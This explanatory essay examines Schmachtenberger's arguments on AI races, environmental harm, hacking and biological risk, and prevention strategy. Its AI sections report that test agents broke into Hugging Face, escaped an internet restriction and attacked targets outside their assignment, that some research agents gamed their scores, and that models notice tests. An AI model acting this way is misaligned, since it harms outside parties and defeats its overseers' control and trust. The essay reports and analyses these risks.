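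Schmachtenberger expects the least cautious people to lead AI development. People who focus on the opportunities reach the market first, and their revenue pays for lobbying and more research. Studying the risks may lead others to conclude that nobody should build the product, which leaves them with nothing to sell. Limited liability adds to the problem because a company may pay a fine for the damage while the people who made the decision keep their gains.

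But a narrow goal does harm only where it conflicts with something it leaves out. AI served a narrow but good goal in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, where AI-supported breast screening found 29 percent more cancers and radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Where a conflict exists, people can set limits, such as a cap on emissions. The danger then depends on whether anyone can impose such limits on competing organizations.

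### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can make AI developers careless even if they all fear the same disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

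A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

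s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
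|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. Extra teams can help, though, when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Knowing other teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions.

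The model supports Schmachtenberger's claim that decent people can end up in a dangerous race. It can't show that rivalry is the source of all the danger, because it assumes a team that takes every precaution is perfectly safe. It also assumes that the race happens once and that teams can't make agreements.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even an enormous shared danger might not slow anyone down. Suppose a developer gains G by racing and would lose D in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is the same whether or not this developer races, its expected loss is also the same, so it races however large D is. But if its restraint would lower the chance of disaster by Δp, restraint is the better choice whenever Δp × D is greater than G. If Δp is 5 percentage points, for example, D has to be more than 20 times G.

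A developer that believes its restraint would change nothing has a reason to race. In a 2024 conversation about AI and the environment on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that nearly everyone who runs a leading AI company argues that holding back would change nothing, and adds that the safest course is for their own company to win. He called this the strongest case of motivated reasoning he had seen, since hardly anyone concludes that a competitor is better qualified and goes to help.

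The benefit of winning is also uncertain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They argue that racing would increase the danger of nuclear conflict and make safety research less effective, so even a selfish powerful country would do better to seek cooperation. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to fear coming second, which means lower enmity in the model.

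Newer theory partly supports the idea that danger can restrain a race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common hazard. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low. A slower pace is harder to sustain when they can't see each other's capabilities, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance makes everyone safer. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust to each other over time. A company that wants to slow down only if its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing.

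Racing may also make rivals harder to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, loosens restraints and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### Training AI to win people over

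In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI becomes less honest when people train it to win customers, votes or attention. Two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions and said which they preferred and why.

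El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. A third AI model looked for false or harmful claims in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Audience preference for the trained model | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
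|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the listing. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The gains in persuasion also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

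The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. The abstract reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 percent on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches per thousand, and separate checks of the untrained model differed by more than that.

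When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language therefore look more reliable than the other effects.

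The experiment also tests something slightly different from rivalry, because both competing messages came from the same model during training. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its AI this way. The results fit Schmachtenberger's 2023 argument about narrow goals better than his earlier one about competition, though competition gives companies a strong reason to adopt such training and to keep it if it works. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system blocked the job, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

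### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this condition in a multipolar trap, since a company loses least by holding back when no competitor is close behind.

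A few months later, two developers did pause some of their training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

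In September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models involving tool use. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some of the leaders also called for a joint slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody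 can enforce it in court.

These events disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long. OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after resuming its largest training run. The pauses also followed incidents that could expose the companies to lawsuits and investigations, and companies may be less willing to pause when the harm falls on others. A better test would be whether a company stays paused while a rival overtakes it.

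By 2024, Schmachtenberger was more hopeful than when he told Rutt that reform is formally impossible. He told Hagens that whoever leads an arms race has enough power to propose a binding agreement instead, and that claims to the contrary are "gibberish". He thinks leaders say they have no choice because they expect to win. Amodei's proposal is roughly the kind of step Schmachtenberger had in mind. Putting evaluators inside companies would also help with the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each company could learn whether the others had slowed down.

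### Electricity, extraction and growth

In the same 2024 conversation, Schmachtenberger described three widening circles of environmental damage from AI. The smallest comes from the energy and materials that AI itself uses. The next comes from AI that helps other industries extract oil and minerals. The widest comes from the growth that AI adds to the whole economy, including parts that seem to have little to do with extraction.

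The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It has since estimated that their use grew by about 17 percent in 2025, which would bring the figure to roughly 485 terawatt-hours. It expects about 945 by 2030, just under 3 percent of world use. The forecast is uncertain, and the agency's scenarios for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700. AI accounts for only part of these totals, but it is the main reason they are growing so fast.

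Schmachtenberger said that data centres use more energy than any country outside the top 16. That is true of electricity, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres account for about 0.3 percent of total energy use. The strain is much greater in a few places, such as Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity.

Schmachtenberger agrees that the data centres are not the main problem. If AI makes it cheaper to find and extract a resource, companies can profitably mine places they would otherwise have left alone, which is a form of the Jevons paradox. He said that 92 percent of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies. The number probably comes from a survey by the consultancy EY, which found only that 92 percent of oil and gas companies were investing in AI or planned to within two years.

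A rough calculation shows how much AI might raise emissions by making oil cheaper to extract. Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing oil by 10 percent, and that for each 1 percent rise in price, producers supply 0.6 percent more oil and people use 0.3 percent less. The price would then fall by about 6.7 percent, and people would burn 2 percent more oil. Since oil releases about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, that would add about 0.24 billion tonnes, more than the roughly 0.18 billion from all data centres in 2024.

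The effect of growth could be larger still, but economists disagree about how much growth to expect. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 1 percent for the United States. If world output rises by 1 to 7 percent and emissions rise half as fast, AI would add 0.2 to 1.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year.

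AI can also reduce emissions, for example by finding gas leaks and running factories and buildings more efficiently. The International Energy Agency estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

| Effect of AI in the mid-2030s | Carbon dioxide, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| Oil that is 10 percent cheaper to produce | +0.2 |
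| Extra economic growth | +0.2 to +1.3 |
| Savings from wide use of existing applications | −1.4 |

The increases total 0.7 to 2.0 billion tonnes, so on these figures AI could either raise or lower emissions. The first, third and fourth rows overlap somewhat. The agency also warns that the savings will not happen on their own. Many of them depend on carbon prices or regulation, while companies already have a reason to use AI to extract more.

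Schmachtenberger proposes that for every megawatt of renewable power added, someone should have to close a megawatt of fossil power. Such a rule, or a firm cap on emissions, would stop cheaper oil from raising total emissions. AI accelerates environmental harm more because of today's laws than because of its nature, and Schmachtenberger has said something close to this.

### Hacking and biology

The evidence that AI increases dangerous capabilities is strongest for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could complete about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. The length of the tasks they could finish without help was doubling about every eight months, and the institute's 2026 results were ahead of that trend.

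In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so success doesn't mean the model could break into a well-guarded company.

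Biology is harder to judge, because a person with good instructions can still fail in the laboratory. The institute's 2025 report found that novices with access to AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from its genetic code. The comparison did not test whether they could carry out the plan.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but neither those differences nor the difference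 in completing the core tasks was statistically significant.

This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that AI already lets amateurs make biological weapons. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 28 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

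The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources. This is a developer's judgement about skilled groups, not a trial result about amateurs. So far, AI seems to have increased the danger from hacking much more clearly than from engineered germs.

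### Whether testing keeps up

If Schmachtenberger's third cause applies to AI, people will build it faster than they learn to check it. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer time horizons reliably.

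Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR has to pay skilled people to do them for comparison. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a 16-hour horizon today would become 128 hours in a year, or more than three working weeks. Evaluators would need many tasks of that length to keep measuring it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic reported that responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, mentioned a possible test in about 13 percent of one set of automated checks.

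AI could also speed up the checking. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic described an experiment on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with perfect supervision. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine AI agents, with five more days and about $18,000, reached 0.97.

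However, the agents' best method did not significantly improve one of Anthropic's full-sized models, and some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The experiment worked as well as it did because a computer could score every attempt. Much of safety research can't be scored this way, because it is hard to know whether a system would behave well in situations nobody has tested. AI is therefore likely to help safety research most where answers are easiest to check. The same ability to run many experiments also helps people build more capable models.

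### Defence, monitoring and agreement

AI that helps attackers can also help defenders. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Developers can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies that maintain important software.

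A head start can help defenders a great deal. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, an attacker gets in 94 percent of the time when each side has a 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw. If early access raises the defender's chance to 90 percent, the attacker gets in only 40 percent of the time. For this danger, the factor m could fall below 1, at least where people install the repairs.

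AI can also make harm more visible. A United Nations programme uses satellites and AI to find large methane leaks, and it had sent governments and companies about 3,500 alerts by late 2025. Only about 12 percent of recent alerts had received a response. Most of the people who could have fixed the leaks had too little reason to do so, as Schmachtenberger would expect. Better monitoring helps most when an agreement already exists and the parties mainly fear that others will cheat, as with an arms treaty.

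There is some evidence that AI can help people reach agreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI system write statements intended to win broad support in small groups that disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended less divided. Schmachtenberger hopes for tools of this kind. He told Hagens that computation could support a new form of collective decision-making, as the printing press supported democracy.

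Schmachtenberger's first reply to this objection is that the most powerful AI belongs to companies and armies, which will mainly use it for their own ends. His second is that strong monitoring is itself dangerous. Past dictators could not read everyone's messages or watch every street, but AI can search far more material than any secret police could. A central authority that used AI to prevent every catastrophe would have no rival strong enough to check it. The factor m could then fall for pandemics but rise for lasting tyranny.

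### Misalignment without rivals

The other main objection concerns the hazard from AI that escapes control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, which can arise whatever the developers intend. They classify competition as a "risk amplifier", a factor that makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. This reverses Schmachtenberger's account by making rivalry the accelerant of a risk caused by a technical problem.

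The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. In a later simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 percent of runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. A single cautious developer would also have to run such tests, and its agents could go wrong in the same way.

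Schmachtenberger can accept this, since he counts autonomous AGI as a separate risk. His claim that AI accelerates other dangers doesn't depend on it. But the point weakens his claim that removing the shared causes would be enough. In 2023 he argued that only a group whose goal was the flourishing of all life could safely build increasingly general AI, and that even this group could only "possibly" succeed. Good intentions would remove the incentive to build something harmful, but the group would still need to know how to give a machine the intended goals.

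The race model can show how much each part might matter. Suppose even a team that takes every precaution has a 10 percent chance of disaster, because nobody fully understands the technology. With five hostile teams that know nothing about one another's capability, the total chance is then 64 percent. Ending the rivalry would lower it to 10 percent. The remaining 10 percent could fall only if researchers learned how to make AI safe or people decided not to build it.

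## Whether prevention should aim at causes or at single risks

Schmachtenberger concludes that people who want to prevent catastrophe should work on the causes instead of on one danger at a time, because the situation is overdetermined. An event is overdetermined when it has more than enough causes to produce it. For example, if two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him, taking away one doesn't save him.

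In the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that the underlying drivers "overdetermine failure". If people prevented a disaster with AI, engineered germs could still cause one. If they stopped overfishing, farms would still lose soil and factories would still release PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals. Dealing with only some of these dangers would delay failure only briefly.

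How long removing a single danger would delay collapse depends on whether the dangers arrive on a schedule or at random. Suppose three kinds of damage would each bring civilization down, after 60, 61 and 63 years. Repairing the first would delay collapse by one year. Schmachtenberger's estimate that solving ocean dead zones would delay collapse by a year at most rests on roughly this picture. But a nuclear war could happen next year or never. If ten such dangers each have a yearly chance of 0.02 percent, the average wait for the first catastrophe is 500 years, and removing one danger lengthens it to about 556.

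If k dangers are equally likely, removing one multiplies the average time until a catastrophe by k/(k − 1), which is a small gain when k is large. Ord's estimates suggest that the dangers are far from equally likely. On his figures, removing the risk from AI alone would roughly halve the chance of an existential catastrophe this century.

In a 2021 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger gave a second reason to distrust single fixes, which is that they move harm elsewhere. If people use nitrogen fertilizer to grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide, they enlarge the dead zones in the ocean. People who expect to be harmed fight the measure, and much of the effort goes into that fight. This explains why many single fixes fail to achieve even their own goals, though it applies less to measures that leave few people worse off, such as the Montreal Protocol.

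### What a viable civilization would need

In the 2018 post on Civilization Emerging, Schmachtenberger calls for using solutions to the generator functions as "design constraints of a viable civilization", meaning conditions that every acceptable design has to meet. His texts contain four such constraints: anti-rivalrous coordination, closed material loops, limits on growth, and choices guided by more than narrow measures. Limiting growth would include leaving some resources alone even when people could profit from them.

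Looking beyond narrow measures is the hardest of these to turn into a rule. In the 2023 conversation on organism.earth, Schmachtenberger defined wisdom as the difference between what a calculation on all the chosen measures recommends and what people should do. He credited the physicist David Bohm with the idea that the trouble starts when people perceive separate parts instead of a whole. An engineer can check whether a factory reuses its waste, but it is unclear how anyone would check an institution for wisdom, since inspectors who used a list of measures would be relying on what he warns against.

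### Open accounts, small groups and shared property

Schmachtenberger made his most concrete proposals in his 2019 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show. He proposed transparent accounting, which would let people see where money and resources go, so that they would do better by taking part in society than by cheating. He also wanted communities in which people know and look after one another, so that others would notice when someone is becoming dangerous.

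Rutt imagined a network of groups no larger than Dunbar's number, with little movement between them because a stranger is a greater risk than a neighbour of thirty years. Schmachtenberger replied that he knew of no way to achieve this while private property exists, because it lets one person get ahead while others lose. He compared society to a body, in which the bones store calcium for every organ that needs it.

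He proposed shared access instead of ownership. He estimated that a shared fleet large enough for the busiest hour could replace private vehicles with about a twentieth as many. The estimate is optimistic but not absurd, since in 2015 the International Transport Forum modelled Lisbon and found that shared self-driving taxis, together with the metro, could replace nine cars in ten.

The comparison with a body leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people have separate interests even when they own nothing, because they care about their own children, status and beliefs. A body's cells have few separate interests because nearly all of them carry the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only through the body's eggs or sperm.

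Some communities have still managed without much private property. The Hutterites, a Christian group now living mostly in Canada and the United States, have held their goods in common since the sixteenth century, with interruptions. Their colonies usually split at around 150 people, which is close to Dunbar's number. Israel's kibbutzim were less strict and more secular, and after a debt crisis in the 1980s most of them began to pay members different wages. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that their more skilled members were more likely to leave. Schmachtenberger's arrangement is therefore possible for small groups with a strong shared faith. But the Hutterites sell their crops in ordinary markets and rely on governments for protection, so they haven't shown that a whole civilization could live this way.

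### Rutt's two objections

Rutt doubted that good conditions would remove the need for defences against sociopaths, who gravitate towards power. Schmachtenberger had seen a figure suggesting that 30 percent of top executives at the largest American companies were sociopaths. In 2010 the psychologists Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and put about 4 percent in the psychopathic range. That is still several times the usual estimate for the general population, so Schmachtenberger may be right that power attracts such people, even though the 30 percent figure is too high.

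A close community can expose a liar, but it protects less well against a shared delusion. In the Salem witch trials of 1692, people accused neighbours they had known for years, and the authorities hanged 19 of the accused. Dividing the world into groups of 150 would create about 55 million groups, and people in one group would not know people in most of the others. Schmachtenberger's remedy is most convincing within a group, but the worst dangers, such as nuclear war, arise between groups.

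Rutt also asked how anyone could judge a proposed change when complex systems are so hard to predict. Schmachtenberger answered by describing the incentives he wanted, which doesn't solve the problem. He had just argued that checking a technology for harm is far harder than inventing it, and a new civilization would have more untested effects than any machine. For example, China's leaders forced almost the whole countryside into communes in 1958, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed.

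Schmachtenberger rejects Marxism and wants volunteers to begin on a small scale. Starting small is a sensible answer to unpredictability because a failed experiment would harm few people, but it is slow, and he thinks time is short.

Schmachtenberger argues that rivals could not turn the new way of cooperating he proposes into a weapon, since adopting it would remove their reasons to fight. He may be wrong, because cooperation inside a group can make the group more dangerous to outsiders. The five nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, ended the wars among themselves with a law of peace, but in 1649 their warriors destroyed the neighbouring Wendat confederacy.

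### The third attractor

An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part interview from August 2022, Schmachtenberger describes chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control that people may build to prevent it as two likely futures for a world with increasingly powerful technology.

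He explained his objection to both in the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification. If several powers compete and none can bind the others, they stay caught in multipolar traps. If a single power can bind everyone, nothing checks it, and its corruption would affect the whole world. An AI that centrally ran the economy would have this fault even if it tracked every externality. He therefore asked for "a third attractor that is neither of those", a form of collective decision-making that can coordinate the world without concentrating power. Bostrom, by contrast, is willing to consider far stronger surveillance as a remedy for the vulnerable world he describes.

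Schmachtenberger has changed his mind about how well an authoritarian state would compete. In 2019 he predicted that a state that watched everyone, which he called the China strategy, would invent too little to keep up. Two years later he told Rutt that China was building high-speed railways while America's parties spent their terms undoing each other's work, and he feared that autocracies with advanced technology might dominate the century. Chinese companies now make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so the later view looks better founded. We therefore can't count on total control to fail, and the case against it has to rest mainly on what it would do to people.

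The third attractor is easier to define by what it excludes, collapse and total control, than by how it would work. Schmachtenberger told Rutt in 2019 that nobody had adequately specified the new system, and that it needed a blueprint before anyone could plan the transition. Today's mixture of markets, elections and treaties also is neither collapse nor total control. He would reply that this mixture is unstable and will slide into one or the other, but people can sometimes keep an unstable system going by correcting it, as a cyclist does to stay upright.

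### When a shared cause is the wrong target

Whether to target a shared cause or a single risk depends on how much of the danger people can remove, how soon, at what cost and with what chance of success. A cause that many dangers share isn't always the best target. Gravity contributes to every fall from a building, but builders put up railings because they can't change gravity.

Sometimes addressing the shared cause is better on all these counts. From 1859 London built sewers that carried waste away from its drinking water. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck mainly an eastern district that the new system didn't yet serve, and typhoid declined as well. The main works took about fifteen years and didn't require Londoners to change what they wanted. Ending rivalry would take much longer and require much more of people.

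The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent, and one large risk accounts for 0.08 percentage points of it. One programme halves that risk after 5 years. Another addresses the causes that the risks share and lowers every risk, but only after 40 years.

| Programme | Chance of surviving 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
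| Halve the large risk after 5 years | 85% | 45% |
| Lower all risks by 10% after 40 years | 83% | 40% |
| Lower all risks by 50% after 40 years | 87% | 58% |
| Halve the large risk after 5 years, then all risks after 40 | 89% | 65% |

Work on causes that lowers all risks only slightly does less good than halving the large one. To do as much good over a century, it would have to lower every risk by about 32 percent. Even a programme meant to halve all risks might fail, and if its chance of working were below 63 percent, the single-risk programme would be the better choice for the next 100 years. Over 500 years, that threshold falls to 37 percent.

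Schmachtenberger would object that the table leaves out the new dangers the causes keep producing. Suppose the large risk stays the same while the others grow by 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 63 percent with no programme, 66 percent if people halve the large risk, and 75 percent if they halve all risks after 40 years. His strategy can therefore be much better if the causes produce danger at such a rate and people know how to weaken them. Even then, work on single risks makes civilization more likely to last the 40 years.

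### The eradication of smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest success against a single danger. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, which took far less vaccine than vaccinating everybody. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If the yearly toll had stayed at 2 million, smallpox would have killed more than 90 million people since 1980.

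The campaign cost about 300 million dollars and did not require ending the Cold War. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958 and donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the work. Each side had its own reason to help, because every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus survived anywhere.

Schmachtenberger could point out that smallpox was a natural disease, so its eradication doesn't contradict his account of human-made risks. He could add that the Soviet Union then secretly produced the virus as a weapon, and that most people alive today have no immunity because countries stopped routine vaccination. Rivalry created a new danger after the original problem was solved, much as he would predict. But so far that danger has caused nowhere near as many deaths as the disease did, so the campaign did far more than briefly postpone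 the harm.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate, because it infected only people, its rash was easy to recognize, and one dose of vaccine protected for years. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and is still unfinished, partly because most infected people show no symptoms. Work on a single risk succeeds when the danger has a weakness people can exploit, and an arms race may not have one.

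### Safeguards against many risks at once

Some measures reduce several risks without remaking society. One is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in the 2002 essay where he defined existential risk. It means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. In biology, this would involve promoting vaccines, protective equipment and sensors, and holding back the development of biological weapons.

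Schmachtenberger would probably reply that all technology is dual use, with both military and civilian applications. He told Hagens in 2023 that a civilian use can make a weapon harder to control, because far more people then acquire the technology. Once companies sold drones for filming, terrorists could buy them too. This objection is serious for AI, which can help with almost any purpose. It is much weaker for face masks or indoor air filters, which are of little use to an attacker and work against a germ whether it came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist.

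Schmachtenberger would probably be more sympathetic to the part about delay. In the 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification, he said that the best way to solve a problem is often to remove or reverse something, but markets reward people for making new things. Protective technology can attract investors more easily than restraint.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a similar programme centred on defence. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that favour defenders over attackers without giving central authorities more power. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, notes that this approach emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence.

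*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strongest argument for such a programme. Governments would struggle to regulate every machine that makes DNA, but if everyone could quickly get vaccines and treatments, an attacker would find it much harder to start a pandemic.

Buterin's aim is close to the third attractor, since he wants safety without central control. Schmachtenberger would still doubt the means, because he expects rivals to answer every advance, and so to meet better defences with better weapons. *Beyond Defensive Technology* also claims that defensive technologies preserve the status quo. Schmachtenberger would consider that a fault, because the status quo keeps producing the dangers. No vaccine or software repair would restore eroded soil or reduce carbon emissions. Defence is therefore a partial programme, best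 suited to attacks and disease, but it can start now without every rival's consent.

Better collective decision-making could help with a wider range of dangers. Yang and Sandberg compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against a gust of wind as well as a misstep. They report that a group's performance depends more on how its members interact than on how clever each one is, and that groups do better when everyone speaks about equally. In one set of experiments, a committed minority of around 25 percent could change a group's conventions. As one example of how such minorities draw attention to a risk, they cite the geochemist Clair Patterson, who built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment.

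Schmachtenberger agrees with much of this, and the Consilience Project is an attempt to act on it. But he told Rutt in 2021 that disinformation and polarization obstruct such efforts. Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and outrage holds it well. Each political side also copies the other's propaganda methods. He thinks new institutions have to grow out of a public that can reason together, because otherwise a few people will impose them on the rest. Such reasoning takes a lot of work. For one of its first analyses, the project processed a couple of thousand news articles about who, if anyone, had planted bricks at the American protests of 2020, and still left some questions open.

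Taiwan has made some progress without waiting for the public to change first. In 2015 its government consulted people about Uber with Polis, a program that groups participants by opinion and shows which statements win support across the groups. People who disagreed about the company agreed on points such as insurance, and officials used several of these points in new rules. Taiwan did this while it still had private property, competing parties and steady disinformation from abroad. But a dispute over taxis is much easier to settle than an arms race, and the government was free to ignore the results.
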